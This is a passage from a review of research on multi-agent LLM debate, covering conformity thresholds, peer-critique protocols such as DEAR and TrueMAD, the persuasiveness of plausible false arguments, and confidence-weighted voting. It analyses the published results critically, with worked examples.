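None of these tasks had a known right answer that an agent could abandon, and an agent that turns down a bad price isn't making a mistake. The results show that a prompt can change how often agents give way, but not whether the change happens in the right cases.

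### How many peers does it take?

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how many peers it takes to persuade an agent. They told an agent that some of its ten peers had accepted a claim, such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston", and asked it to adopt or decline the claim. They read the probability of each reply directly from the model. The agent's threshold is the number of accepting peers at which it becomes more likely than not to adopt the claim.

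With Qwen2.5-3B, four personas gave three kinds of behaviour:

- **Hardened** and **skeptical** agents never adopted the claim, even when it was plausible and all ten peers accepted it.
- **Trusting** agents, whose prompt told them to go along with enough trusted peers unless a claim was clearly false, needed more peers for less plausible claims.
- **Credulous** agents adopted plausible and implausible claims alike after a single peer.

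Only the trusting agents' responses depended on what the claim said. In a debate, the first two personas would reject corrections along with errors, and the credulous one would accept both. The trusting prompt made Mistral-7B even more selective than Qwen, with a threshold of 2.1 peers for 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C.

Another set of prompts omitted the personality words and described only how much weight an agent should give its peers. They ranged from telling the agent to rely on its own judgment ("peers barely move you") to telling it to rely almost entirely on peer consensus. These prompts moved Qwen's thresholds across the full range, from ignoring ten peers to yielding to hardly any. Mistral followed the same order, but it began to yield later along the scale and then did so more abruptly, so a setting that gives one model a middling threshold doesn't do the same for the other.

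This is the best evidence that wording alone can set an agent anywhere from holding firm to giving way easily. But it comes from two small models judging forecasts they couldn't check, and they were given a count of peers without any arguments. Bilgin's agents, which had arguments to answer and beliefs to defend, were much harder to make give way easily.

### A setting outside the prompt

An alternative is to have a separate program keep the agent's position, as in Akbar and colleagues' experiment. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, control such a program with two numbers. Anchoring, a, sets the weight of the arguments the agent starts with, and uptake, u, sets the weight of those it meets later. The program scores the strength of each argument, s, from 0 to 1, and then adds

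ln(1 + s × a) for a starting argument, or ln(1 + s × u) for a later one,

counting arguments for the proposition as positive and arguments against it as negative. It converts the total into a stance between −1 (opposed) and +1 (in favour).

For example, an agent might start with eight arguments in favour, each of strength 0.7, and anchoring of 0.7. They add up to 3.19, which gives a stance of +0.92. Bringing the agent back to neutral takes about 24 opposing arguments of the same strength if uptake is 0.2, but only about six if uptake is 1.

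In 15-round debates on compulsory voting, agents started with stances near +0.93 and faced a fixed series of counter-arguments. Raising uptake from 0.2 to 1 moved GPT-4o-mini's final stance from +0.81 to −0.49. At the highest uptake, Qwen 3.5 9B ended at −0.96 and Gemma 4 E4B at −0.99. Raising uptake shifted all three models in the same direction, but even here the same setting produced different final stances because the models still wrote the messages.

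Yang and colleagues also compared the program with a prompt that asked agents to reconsider their stance after every message. Pairs started 1.5 apart on the same scale and finished 0.53 apart with the program and 1.12 apart with the prompt, as judged from what they wrote. The agents discussed contested issues with no answer key, so these results don't show whether they moved closer to the truth. The program's clearer advantage is that anyone can trace which argument moved an agent and by how much. But its strength scores come from a model trained on people's ratings of argument quality, so a well-made argument for a wrong answer would still move the agent.

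### Do good and bad changes move together?

A prompt that changes how easily an agent gives way in general is of limited use if it changes good and bad revisions by the same proportion. For example, if it doubles both the share of wrong answers the agent corrects and the share of right answers it drops, it also doubles the discussion's net effect on accuracy, whether that effect is a gain or a loss.

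Consider again an agent that fixes three tenths of its wrong answers and drops a tenth of its right ones:

| Starting accuracy | Both rates at zero | Both halved | Unchanged | Both doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | +1 point | +2 points | +4 points |
| 0.90 | 0 | −3 points | −6 points | −12 points |

Such a prompt can enlarge a gain or shrink a loss, but it can't turn one into the other, and the best setting is always at one end of the scale. The prompt can still help if somebody already knows which end is right, for instance when a strong model reads answers from much weaker peers. To do better, a prompt has to change one rate more than the other.

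Generic advice to think harder hasn't reliably controlled how easily an agent gives way. Qu and colleagues tried asking models to reason step by step, and asking them to reflect before revising. Step-by-step reasoning reduced both harmful and beneficial changes, partly because models went back to their first answers. They did this more often after a harmful change than after a beneficial one, which is a small advantage, but step-by-step reasoning also made them more likely to keep a wrong answer when every peer was right.

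*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) gives a general reason to expect this. To block harmful changes and let beneficial ones through, an agent has to know whether its original answer was right. Across six model families, models' ability to tell their own right answers from their wrong ones scored between about 0.64 and 0.89 (0.5 is chance). When Hu pushed the models' internal activity along the direction that tracks correctness, the models changed how often they revised, but harmful and beneficial revisions still rose and fell together.

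The argument limits what a prompt can achieve but doesn't rule out improvement. A score of 0.89 is well above chance, and a peer's message can help an agent see that it was wrong, as the factoring of 1001 does in the cube puzzle. An agent with a fixed level of agreeableness uses neither source of information.

Some prompts try to add the missing condition. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) tests conformity with a prompt that tells the agent to check others' answers against its own knowledge, and to be open to agreeing "when their answers are correct". An agent can do the checking, but to follow the second part it would already have to know which answers are correct, which is what the discussion is supposed to settle.

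## Does it help to tell agents to change only for a new argument or a specific error?

This instruction can help if peers offer criticism that the agent can check. The evidence that it works by itself is weak, because agents also accept specific arguments that are false and often have trouble finding their own mistakes.

The idea behind such instructions comes from social psychology. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, distinguished two reasons people go along with a group. They may want to meet other people's expectations (normative influence), or they may accept what others say as evidence about the facts (informational influence). An agent that changes its answer only when somebody shows it a mistake should not be swayed by normative influence but should still respond to informational influence.

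The rule also discards some information. In the earlier example of an agent that was 70% sure of its answer, three independent dissenters were reason enough to switch, even though they explained nothing. An agent that requires an argument would ignore them. The loss is small when the peers are copies of one model, because their agreement is weak evidence anyway. It is larger when they are different models that seldom make the same mistakes.

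### Re-derive first, then look for a specific mistake

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, put the rule into the prompts of a debate system called DEAR. An agent receives the question, its own previous response and the responses of some of its peers, followed by a two-step protocol:

1. Before reading the peers, derive the key steps again independently.
2. Then scan the peers' responses, and consider an objection only if it points to a "SPECIFIC step" that contains a wrong number, formula or factual claim.

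An agent with no peers to read must instead pick the step it is least certain of, work it out from scratch, and correct it only if it finds a concrete error.

One published transcript concerns a Feynman diagram, a drawing of a particle interaction. An estimate of the diagram's size contains the factor 1/(4π)⁶, and the question asks how many loops the diagram has. Each loop contributes 1/(4π)², so the answer is three. One agent said three, and the other two said six because they mistook the exponent for the number of loops.

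In the next round, the agent with the right answer saw no peer responses and kept its answer. One of the others read both responses, noticed that neither had justified its way of counting, worked out the factor for a single loop, and changed to three. The last agent kept its answer for another round, then changed after both peers had explained that the exponent is twice the number of loops. So the first agent to change did so after re-deriving the result itself, and the second after reading a specific argument.

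The re-derivation can't be as independent as the protocol implies, because the peers' responses come before the protocol in the same prompt and the model has already processed them when it starts to write. Batra and colleagues found that many changes in debate are already made before the agent writes any reasoning, so the re-derivation may only justify a choice that the peers' answers have shaped. A safer protocol would ask for the re-derivation in a separate call and show the peers' responses afterwards.

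DEAR's results with three Qwen3-8B agents look very good. The table compares ordinary debate with DEAR and gives the rates at which an outnumbered agent went over to the majority:

| Questions | Right agent joins a wrong majority | Wrong agent joins a right majority | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 43.3% → 12.5% | 65.2% → 84.2% | 93.5% → 94.0% |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 51.4% → 18.3% | 73.9% → 82.5% | 76.3% → 85.0% |
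| School science (ARC-C) | 22.5% → 14.2% | 74.5% → 94.5% | 90.0% → 93.3% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 41.7% → 18.3% | 79.3% → 86.7% | 68.8% → 80.8% |

Harmful changes fell and beneficial ones rose, whereas general instructions to be more or less agreeable have not had both effects. Some of the rates must be based on few cases, since a group that answers 94% of grade-school maths questions correctly rarely has a wrong majority.

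Nobody knows how much of this comes from the instruction. DEAR also has two trained controllers, one that chooses which peers each agent reads and one that sets how random the agent's output is. Wu and colleagues tested versions without the agents' personas, without each controller, and with a simpler way of combining evidence, but they didn't test one without the review protocol. Disabling the choice of peers hurt performance the most, especially on hard questions.

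They also don't say whether the agents in the ordinary debates received the same protocol. The protocol may explain part of the difference between the two systems, but only if those agents didn't receive it.

### Making a peer look for the mistake

An agent that waits for a specific objection will wait a long time if nobody makes one. In an ordinary debate, every agent explains its own answer and no agent has to examine anyone else's. Bao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Sharing*, add that task in a procedure called TrueMAD:

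1. Four agents answer the question separately.
2. Each agent reads each peer's response and writes advice addressed to that peer, which makes twelve messages. The advice can point out an error, but it can also support a sound argument, refine an incomplete one or ask a question.
3. Each agent reads all the answers and the three messages addressed to it, and then revises its own response. It is free to reject the advice.
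4. The agents repeat the advice and the revision until each has revised four times.

The main experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B on 90 problems from AIME, a school maths competition, 198 graduate-level science questions and 200 questions from TruthfulQA. The table shows how often individual agents were right at the end:

| Procedure | AIME | Graduate science | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 23.1% | 52.8% | 77.2% |
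| Ordinary debate | 29.8% | 54.1% | 77.9% |
| Debate, told to evaluate peers' answers | 30.4% | 55.3% | 78.0% |
| Debate with self-criticism | 33.3% | 54.6% | 75.2% |
| Debate with untargeted notes | 31.5% | 56.4% | 77.1% |
| TrueMAD | 35.4% | 58.0% | 79.3% |

Telling agents to evaluate their peers' answers and offer support, counterarguments or questions improved on ordinary debate by only 0.6 points on average, compared with 3.6 for TrueMAD. The instruction is milder than DEAR's protocol because it sets no condition for changing an answer, but the comparison suggests that a general request for criticism helps much less than assigning an agent to write it.

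The extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain either. In the self-criticism version, each agent wrote three critiques of its own response and then received them. In the version with untargeted notes, the agents wrote twelve comments on the answers as a whole, and a program distributed them at random. Both versions used as many extra calls as TrueMAD, but they gained only 0.4 and 1.1 points on average over ordinary debate, and both lost accuracy on TruthfulQA. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each procedure generated its own first answers, and TrueMAD's AIME scores varied by more than two points between runs.

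TrueMAD also raised the accuracy of the group's vote by 3.5 points on average, but Bao and colleagues did not compare it with a plain vote among independent answers. TrueMAD takes 68 calls per question (20 responses and 48 pieces of advice), compared with 20 for ordinary debate, and a vote among 68 independent answers might be just as accurate.

The improvement came mostly from questions that most of the four agents got wrong at first. On these, TrueMAD raised final accuracy from 7.6% to 14.7% on AIME, from 9.8% to 17.2% on graduate science and from 6.6% to 15.7% on TruthfulQA. When at least three agents were right at first, the two procedures' final accuracies were within two points of each other. On AIME, a lone agent with the right answer persuaded at least one peer by the next round 55% of the time under TrueMAD, up from 25%.

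Another way to see the effect is to divide the rate at which wrong agents correct themselves by the rate at which right agents go wrong. Bao and colleagues treat a ratio below 1 as a bad sign, but the break-even point depends on the starting accuracy A. By the formula given earlier, accuracy rises when the ratio exceeds A / (1 − A):

| | AIME | Graduate science | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio needed at a single agent's accuracy | 0.30 | 1.12 | 3.38 |
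| Ordinary debate | 0.85 | 1.28 | 4.31 |
| TrueMAD | 1.96 | 1.65 | 4.81 |

On AIME, ordinary debate helped even though it scored only 0.85, because the agents started with 23% of their answers right and so had few correct answers to lose. TrueMAD exceeded the threshold by more than ordinary debate did on all three sets. Its advantage was largest in competition maths, where a peer can point to a line of working and the recipient can redo it.

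The gain also appeared with other models and a different kind of debate. On AIME, targeted advice raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini agents from 62.9% to 67.3% and that of Qwen3-32B agents from 24.0% to 27.7%. When the four Qwen3-30B-A3B agents each used a different problem-solving strategy, advice added another 4.7 points on average across the three sets.

TrueMAD gives the agent better material but sets no rule for when to yield. *PEAR* (2026) comes closer to a rule by requiring an agent that receives targeted critiques to mark each one as accepted or rejected when it revises. These marks would also let researchers count how often agents accept bad criticism.

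### Stepping in when agreement looks empty

A system can also let the debate run and intervene only when agents seem to agree without thinking. Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025), in *CONSENSAGENT*, look for these signs:

- **Swapping:** most of the agents exchange answers with one another.
- **Copying:** agents adopt a peer's answer and give an explanation that scores above 80% on a measure of similarity to the peer's.
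- **Stalling:** most of the agents repeat their own answers from round to round without reaching agreement.

When one of these signs appears, a version of GPT-4o trained for the purpose rewrites the question, and the agents discuss the new version. Swapping or copying set off the rewriter in 15% to 40% of cases, and stalling in 3% to 7%.

The test for copying doesn't distinguish empty agreement from real persuasion. An agent persuaded by a sound proof will probably repeat it, so its explanation will look copied. An unnecessary rewrite may do little harm, but the count of copied answers is an unreliable measure of sycophancy.

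Pitre and colleagues tested a mixed group of Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-4o agents on 100 questions from each of six sets:

| Questions | Without rewriting | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of books that meet given conditions | 63% | 80% |
| Family relationships | 42% | 62% |
| Facts that take several steps to find | 54% | 60% |
| Everyday ethics | 70% | 78% |
| Grade-school maths | 88% | 96% |
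| Trivia | 43% | 77% |

Copying and swapping fell by 7% to 30% after a rewrite, partly because the debates ended sooner. But debate was not always the best option. On the multi-step factual questions, GPT-4o working alone scored 64% by refining its answers and then voting among them.

A rule about when to agree probably accounts for little of these large gains. Some of the rewritten questions include an instruction not to agree without a reason, but most of the added text explains the question, and the average length grows from 30 words to 100. Although the rewriter interrupts the debate, its only input is the original question, and its training examples came from a process that used the correct answers. In a separate comparison, asking a model without that training to make the question more specific gave results 16 to 23 points lower.

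Some of the rewrites contain much of the solution. In one family puzzle, Wayne has a son called Matthew and a father called Henry, and Johanna also has a son called Matthew. The question is how Johanna and Henry are related. The rewrite includes the fact that Wayne is Johanna's husband, which is the step the agents were supposed to work out.

Rewriting the instructions can also introduce a mistake. In one maths problem, a boy has $20 left in his monthly cinema budget and wants $10 worth of snacks, so he can afford one more $10 ticket. The rewritten instructions subtract the price of both the snacks and the ticket, then divide the remainder by the ticket price, which gives zero. Because all the agents receive the same instructions, they could all make this mistake, and their agreement would then look like confirmation.

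### Specific and wrong

A rule that admits specific arguments also admits plausible false ones. Hao and colleagues measured how persuasive these are by showing an agent the answer of one peer, always wrong, in four forms:

- the bare answer
- the answer with an assertion that it is correct
- the answer with a general passage saying that it fits the question well, without discussing the question's content
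- the answer with a false but plausible argument about the question, written by GPT-5.4

The prompt presented the correct answer as the agent's own previous one. The table shows how often the agent adopted the peer's wrong answer, in 500 cases for each form and model:

| What the peer provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
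| General passage | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Specific false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The specific argument was the most persuasive form for all three models. DeepSeek was good at ignoring empty support, and it adopted the answer less often after the general passage than after the assertion. But it did so three times as often after a specific falsehood as after the general passage.

We can't infer much about ordinary debates from these percentages, because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o seemed likely to abandon a correct answer after reading its peers' reasoning. This choice also makes the comparison between models unfair to GPT-4o. In 247 of the 500 cases, the prompt attributed a correct answer to GPT-4o that it had not given. In 193 of those, its real first answer was the same wrong answer that the peer now gave.

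The general passage was also about 130 tokens longer than the assertion, and the specific argument was about 100 tokens longer than the general passage. Length alone probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the longer general passage lowered adoption for DeepSeek and barely changed it for Qwen. Some of the effect could still come from differences in presentation.

Other versions of the experiment support the main result. In one with different materials, GPT-4o chose the planted answer in 8.2% of cases when it saw no peer response, 63.6% when it saw a peer's answer without an argument, and 77.8% when it saw a specific false argument. The specific argument was also more persuasive than the general passage when Qwen3-Max, rather than GPT-5.4, wrote the argument.

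One of the false arguments shows why specificity is a poor filter. The question is about GARCH(1,1), a standard model of how volatility changes over time, and which features of financial returns it can capture. The peer argues that the model captures "leverage effects" (volatility rising more after a fall in prices than after an equal gain) but not fat tails (frequent extreme returns). Both claims are wrong. The model squares past shocks, so it treats gains and falls alike, and its changing volatility produces fat tails.

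An agent following DEAR's protocol would have to consider this argument, because it disputes a specific factual claim. To reject it, the agent would have to know how the model works or write out the formula.

An objection is more useful the more often peers raise it against wrong answers than against right ones. Suppose an agent is 70% sure of its answer, and a peer claims to find a faulty step in 95% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones. The peer's objection then lowers the agent's confidence only to 66%. Now suppose the agent checks the step, and objections survive this check 90% of the time when the answer is wrong but 30% when it is right. An objection that survives lowers the agent's confidence to 40%, and the agent should switch.

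Almost all the useful evidence in this example comes from checking the objection. Requiring an agent to name a specific step makes that check possible, but a model that can write a plausible objection to nearly anything will meet the requirement whether or not its objection is sound.

### When the agent has to find the reason itself

Hao and colleagues also tested an instruction of this kind. In their "independence" prompt, they told each agent to re-evaluate the question and not to change its answer merely because others chose differently. The agent should change only if it could identify "a concrete reason" why its first answer was wrong or incomplete and why the alternative was better. The agents saw their peers' answers but no reasoning, so they had to find that reason themselves.

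In the more favourable test, the researchers used the answer key to select GPT-4o agents that had started with the right answer and had kept it when reconsidering alone. They then ranked these agents by their predicted risk of giving in to peers:

| Group of 294 cases | Right answers abandoned for a peer's wrong one | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 52.7% → 39.1% | 42.5% → 57.1% |
| Random | 21.8% → 20.1% | 74.5% → 78.6% |
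| Lowest risk | 7.1% → 6.8% | 89.1% → 91.8% |

The prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points in the high-risk group, and the smaller gains in the other two groups could be due to chance. But every agent in this test started with the right answer, so any prompt that discouraged change would have raised accuracy, and agents that obeyed an order never to change would have scored 100%.

A real system has no answer key, so in the second test the researchers used their statistical model, described earlier, to pick the 20% of agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer, and gave those agents the prompt. In that group, harmful changes fell by 1.4 points and beneficial ones by 2.1. Accuracy changed by −0.8 points (95% confidence interval −3.5 to +2.0), so the test detected no gain or loss.

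One reason for the disappointing result may be that the rule is hardest to follow for agents with wrong answers. An agent with a right answer only has to find no fault in it, while an agent with a wrong answer has to find a mistake it has already missed once. A peer's answer without any reasoning gives it little help in finding that mistake, whereas TrueMAD's advice at least indicates where to look.

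The prompt made agents less likely to change their answers without a good reason. Its largest effect was on switches from one wrong answer to another, which fell by 5.5 points, but preventing those switches doesn't increase the number of correct answers.

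## Does weighting peers by stated confidence improve the group's answers?

It can, if agents tend to be more confident when they are right. Using confidence has usually raised the accuracy of a debate by a few points, but its advantage over a plain majority vote is smaller. It makes the group's answers worse on questions where agents are confidently wrong.

A group can use confidence to weight its final vote, or show it to the agents during the discussion to help them decide whom to believe. Researchers can also train agents to state their confidence accurately and to act on their peers' confidence. Most systems combine at least two of these, so it is often unclear which one produced a gain.

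### Two people and a faint patch

The idea of weighting peers by confidence comes from research on people. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, showed pairs of people two brief displays of six striped patches. One patch in one of the displays had slightly stronger contrast, and each person said privately which display contained it. If they disagreed, they discussed it and gave a joint answer. Pairs who were about equally good at the task did better together than either person did alone. When one person was much better than the other, the pair did worse than that person alone.

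Both results fit a model in which people tell each other accurately how sure they are, and the pair goes with whoever is surer. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* gives the model's formula. If s₁ and s₂ are the two people's sensitivities to the contrast, then

the pair's sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂) / √2.

Two people who each have a sensitivity of 1 reach 1.41 together. If one has a sensitivity of 1 and the other 0.3, they reach only 0.92, which is worse than the better one alone. The pair beats its better member only if the weaker member is more than about 41% as sensitive.

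Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, found that taking the more confident person's answer gave the same kind of benefit when people were paired artificially and never talked. But on questions that most people got wrong, this gave worse answers than the better person alone, because confidence reflected how many others shared an answer, not how accurate it was. The same could happen with copies of one model, which are equally able but often share misconceptions.

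*Does interaction matter?* reports that following the more confident partner worked as well as discussion when the partners were nearly equal in reliability, but worse than discussion when their reliability differed. People who talk can also judge how far to trust each other's confidence.

### One vote that outweighs two

*ReConcile* (2023) was an early attempt to use confidence in discussions among language models. Different models answer a question, state their confidence between 0 and 1, and discuss it for several rounds. As the prompts reproduced in *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) show, each agent sees its peers' confidence next to their answers. The final vote also uses confidence:

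score of an answer = the sum of f(confidence) over the agents that gave it.

The function f adjusts the stated confidence, because models give high scores to nearly everything and the raw numbers hardly differ. Suppose that f turns 0.95 into 0.8 and 0.75 into 0.3:

| Agent | Answer | Stated confidence | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Second | B | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Third | B | 0.75 | 0.3 |

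B wins a plain vote by two to one, and it still wins by 1.50 to 0.95 when votes are weighted by raw confidence. With the adjusted weights, A wins by 0.8 to 0.6.

If one agent answers A with 0.95 confidence and two answer B with 0.75 confidence, whether the group should choose A depends on how accurate their stated confidence is. If the agents are independent, their confidence is calibrated, and A and B are the only options, the first agent's answer multiplies the odds on A by 19 and each of the others divides them by 3. Starting from even odds, this gives A odds of 19/9, or a probability of 68%, so the group should overrule the majority. But if the first agent's "0.95" answers are right only 80% of the time, the probability of A falls to 31%. The group should choose A only if those answers are right more than 90% of the time.

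On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, the weighted vote in *ReConcile* beat both a plain majority vote and the most confident agent's answer.

### Showing an agent how sure its peer is

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, paired GPT-4o-mini with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. Each agent first answered alone, and then the two took turns for two more rounds. In those rounds they read the debate so far, with a confidence score from 0 to 100 beside each answer. Lin and Hooi prompted them to pay special attention to the scores and to look more closely at answers with low ones. The group's final answer was the more confident agent's answer.

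Lin and Hooi obtained the confidence scores either by asking the agent for a number or by calculating one from the probability the model had given to the words of its answer. Both kinds of score were too high. On BIGGSM, a set of long arithmetic problems, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 57 points for GPT-4o-mini and 69 for Llama.

The researchers therefore recalibrated the scores on separate questions with known answers. Their most reliable method was Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to convert the raw score into a chance of being right. On the questions used to fit the curve, Platt scaling reduced the two gaps to 2 and 4 points.

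| Partner of GPT-4o-mini, and questions | No confidence | Stated, raw | Stated, recalibrated | From probabilities, raw | From probabilities, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BIGGSM | 62.1% | 60.8% | 65.5% | 62.7% | 63.2% |
| Llama, mixed reasoning (BBH) | 73.0% | 76.3% | 76.7% | 74.8% | 76.3% |
| Llama, MMLU | 78.3% | 82.9% | 83.1% | 80.4% | 83.3% |
| Llama, competition maths (MATH) | 69.3% | 73.0% | 72.5% | 71.9% | 71.1% |
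| Phi-4, BIGGSM | 69.3% | 70.8% | 73.0% | 69.4% | 74.7% |
| Phi-4, BBH | 73.8% | 76.0% | 78.1% | 77.8% | 77.7% |
| Phi-4, MMLU | 80.5% | 82.9% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 83.5% |
| Phi-4, MATH | 75.5% | 78.4% | 78.4% | 78.4% | 78.5% |
| Average | 72.7% | 75.1% | 76.3% | 74.4% | 76.0% |

Raw stated confidence added 2.4 points on average, and recalibrating it added another 1.2. When Lin and Hooi instead sorted the stated scores into bins and replaced each score with its bin's accuracy, the average fell to 74.1%, lower than with the raw scores.

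Part of the gain could come from breaking ties, because without confidence scores, the group's answer was chosen at random when the two agents still disagreed at the end. But the agents' own answers also improved. With Llama on MMLU, recalibrated probabilities raised the group's accuracy by 5.0 points and the two debaters' average accuracy by 4.1, so most of the improvement happened during the discussion.

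The confidence scores may not explain all of that gain, because the prompts that mentioned confidence also told agents to re-examine doubtful answers. The gain was smaller in groups of three, and Lin and Hooi didn't compare their debates with a plain vote among independent answers. On BIGGSM, Phi-4 alone scored 76.0%, higher than in any of its debates with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Bahrami's unequal pairs showed the same pattern.

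One published debate shows how loosely agents can use confidence scores. The question was which crops people grew at Yangshao sites in ancient China. GPT-4o-mini chose an option that included maize, with a confidence of 71. Llama ruled that option out, with a confidence of 85, because maize came from the Americas. GPT-4o-mini switched for that reason, which was a good one. In the last round, however, it also cited a confidence of 92 that Llama had never given, and Llama cited its own score of 85 as further support for its argument.

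### Training agents to state confidence and use it

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, argue that accurate confidence scores are not enough, because agents may ignore or misread them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in two stages with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward.

The first stage taught the model to score its own answers from 0 (unsure) to 10 (certain). With the score converted to a number w between 0 and 1, the reward is proportional to

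ln(w) if the answer is right, and ln(1 − w) if it is wrong.

This reward is highest on average when the model reports its confidence honestly. A model that is right 70% of the time averages −0.61 per answer if it states 0.7, but −0.76 if it states 0.9, because overstating its confidence loses more reward on wrong answers than it gains on right ones.

The second stage trained the model to revise its answer after reading its peers' responses and scores. The total reward was

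λ₁ × (1 if the revised answer is right, 0 if not) + λ₂ × (the confidence reward),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between accuracy and calibration. Nothing in it directly rewards following a confident peer. An agent has to discover that doing so leads to right answers.

The models learned a shortcut during training, giving only a final answer and ignoring their peers. To stop this, Zhu and colleagues added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced", so the training also rewarded agents for sounding engaged. They set the scale of this reward at 5, compared with 10 for a right answer and 3 for calibration.

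After the first stage, the chance that a right answer had a higher confidence score than a wrong one, counting ties as half, rose from 58% to 75% for Qwen and from 64% to 76% for Llama. But stated confidence still differed from actual accuracy by about 15 points for Qwen and 17 for Llama.

### Why weighted counting can drift toward the right answer

Zhu and colleagues also extend the model from *Debate or Vote*, in which agents count their peers' answers and don't become more accurate on average. In the new version, each answer adds its confidence to the count instead of adding one. If S is the total of an agent's counts, p its probability of answering correctly, W the total confidence of the answers it reads, and C the part of W behind the correct answer, then

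new probability = (S × p + C) / (S + W).

The probability rises if the correct answer's share of the confidence, C/W, is larger than p. According to the theorem, it rises on average if agents are identical, all read one another, and express more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones.

Suppose five agents again have counts (3, 2), so each answers correctly 60% of the time. They attach a confidence of 0.8 to 70% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones, and 0.4 to the rest, which makes the scores about as informative as Llama's before training. After one round, the expected probability of a correct answer rises to 0.616 with confidence weights and stays at 0.60 without them.

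The theorem describes individual agents, so it doesn't show that a weighted debate beats a vote, although the paper draws that conclusion. In this example, a plain vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time. A vote weighted by confidence would be right 73.3% of the time, without any discussion. Zhu and colleagues' experiments don't include a weighted vote.

The proof also has a gap, because it replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of two averages, and the two can differ. The conclusion still holds if agents answer independently and right answers are more likely than wrong ones to exceed any given level of confidence. This condition is somewhat stronger than the original, but the example meets it.

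### What if the agents are confidently wrong?

The theorem requires confidence to track correctness at every point in every debate. Good average calibration on a benchmark doesn't guarantee this, because a model can still give its highest confidence to wrong answers on certain questions.

Suppose the five agents face a question that appeals to a common misconception. They answer correctly 40% of the time, and they state the higher confidence in 70% of their wrong answers and 40% of their right ones. This reverses the previous example, so the expected probability of a correct answer falls from 0.40 to 0.384 in one round. A plain vote would be right 31.7% of the time and a weighted vote only 26.7%.

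With these numbers, weighting gains as much on an ordinary question as it loses on a misleading one, so it helps overall if ordinary questions are more common. It could hurt overall on a set of questions chosen to be misleading.

Zhu and colleagues didn't test such questions separately, but Lin and Hooi recorded how often the right agent was also the more confident one when two agents disagreed. On BIGGSM, using raw confidence scores computed from probabilities, the right agent was more confident in only 22 of 98 disagreements between GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4. The pair's accuracy was 69.4%, about the same as without confidence scores. After recalibration, the right agent was more confident in 84 of 103 disagreements, and accuracy rose to 74.7%.

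Much of that problem arose because the two models' confidence scores were on different scales. Recalibration can correct this, but it can't help when a misconception leaves a model as confident in a wrong answer as in a right one. On the mixed reasoning questions, even recalibrated scores were higher for the correct agent in only 61% of the initial disagreements. This fell to 51% among the disagreements that remained after a round of debate, so confidence was of little use on the questions the agents couldn't settle by argument.

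An agent that reads arguments doesn't have to follow the scores. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, five agents consider which phase the Moon is in if it sets at noon:

| Answer | Agents | Confidence scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full moon | 2 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| Waning crescent | 2 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| Third quarter | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The right answer is the third quarter, which has the fewest supporters and the lowest total. One of the agents that had said "full moon" switched to the third quarter after reading the others' reasoning. The theorem's weighted count would have counted against this switch. The agent then gave its new answer a confidence of 8, while still calling a full moon possible in its explanation.

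### A small gain over voting

Zhu and colleagues ran five-round debates among five copies of each model. They compared the trained agents with a majority vote on first answers, and with agents trained to pick the best answer without the confidence reward. The table gives the advantage of confidence training in percentage points:

| Questions | Over a vote, Qwen | Over a vote, Llama | Over training without the confidence reward, Qwen | Over training without the confidence reward, Llama |
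|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | +0.2 | +1.2 | +3.9 | −0.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | +0.2 | +1.6 | +5.2 | +0.5 |
| Sentence completion | +2.0 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| MMLU | +0.5 | +0.9 | +1.7 | +1.3 |
| Graduate science | +1.5 | +6.2 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| School science (ARC) | +3.1 | +5.0 | +0.1 | +2.2 |

The advantage over a vote averages just over one point for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. Several differences are too small to mean much, and a vote takes much less compute because it needs neither training nor discussion.

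Comparing against the version trained without the confidence reward is the better test of what confidence contributes. Llama's largest gain, 6.2 points on graduate science, has little to do with calibration, since the version without the reward scored within 0.2 points of the version with it. Qwen's largest advantages over the version without the reward were on grade-school maths and CommonsenseQA, partly because that version scored below a plain vote on both.

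The training seemed to improve how the agents revised their answers. The trained Qwen agents corrected more of their wrong answers and kept more of their right ones than agents in an ordinary debate that started from the same first answers. Instructions to be more or less agreeable have usually raised one of these rates and lowered the other. However, no matched run had the trained agents reconsider alone, so some of the improvement may come from better reasoning rather than better use of peers.

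### Diverse starting answers

Zhu and colleagues' other proposal, which doesn't use confidence, is to start the debate with more varied answers. Their system samples ten answers and picks five that include as many different answers as possible. The share of questions on which at least one of the five was right rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama.

Averaged over the six benchmarks, the groups scored as follows:

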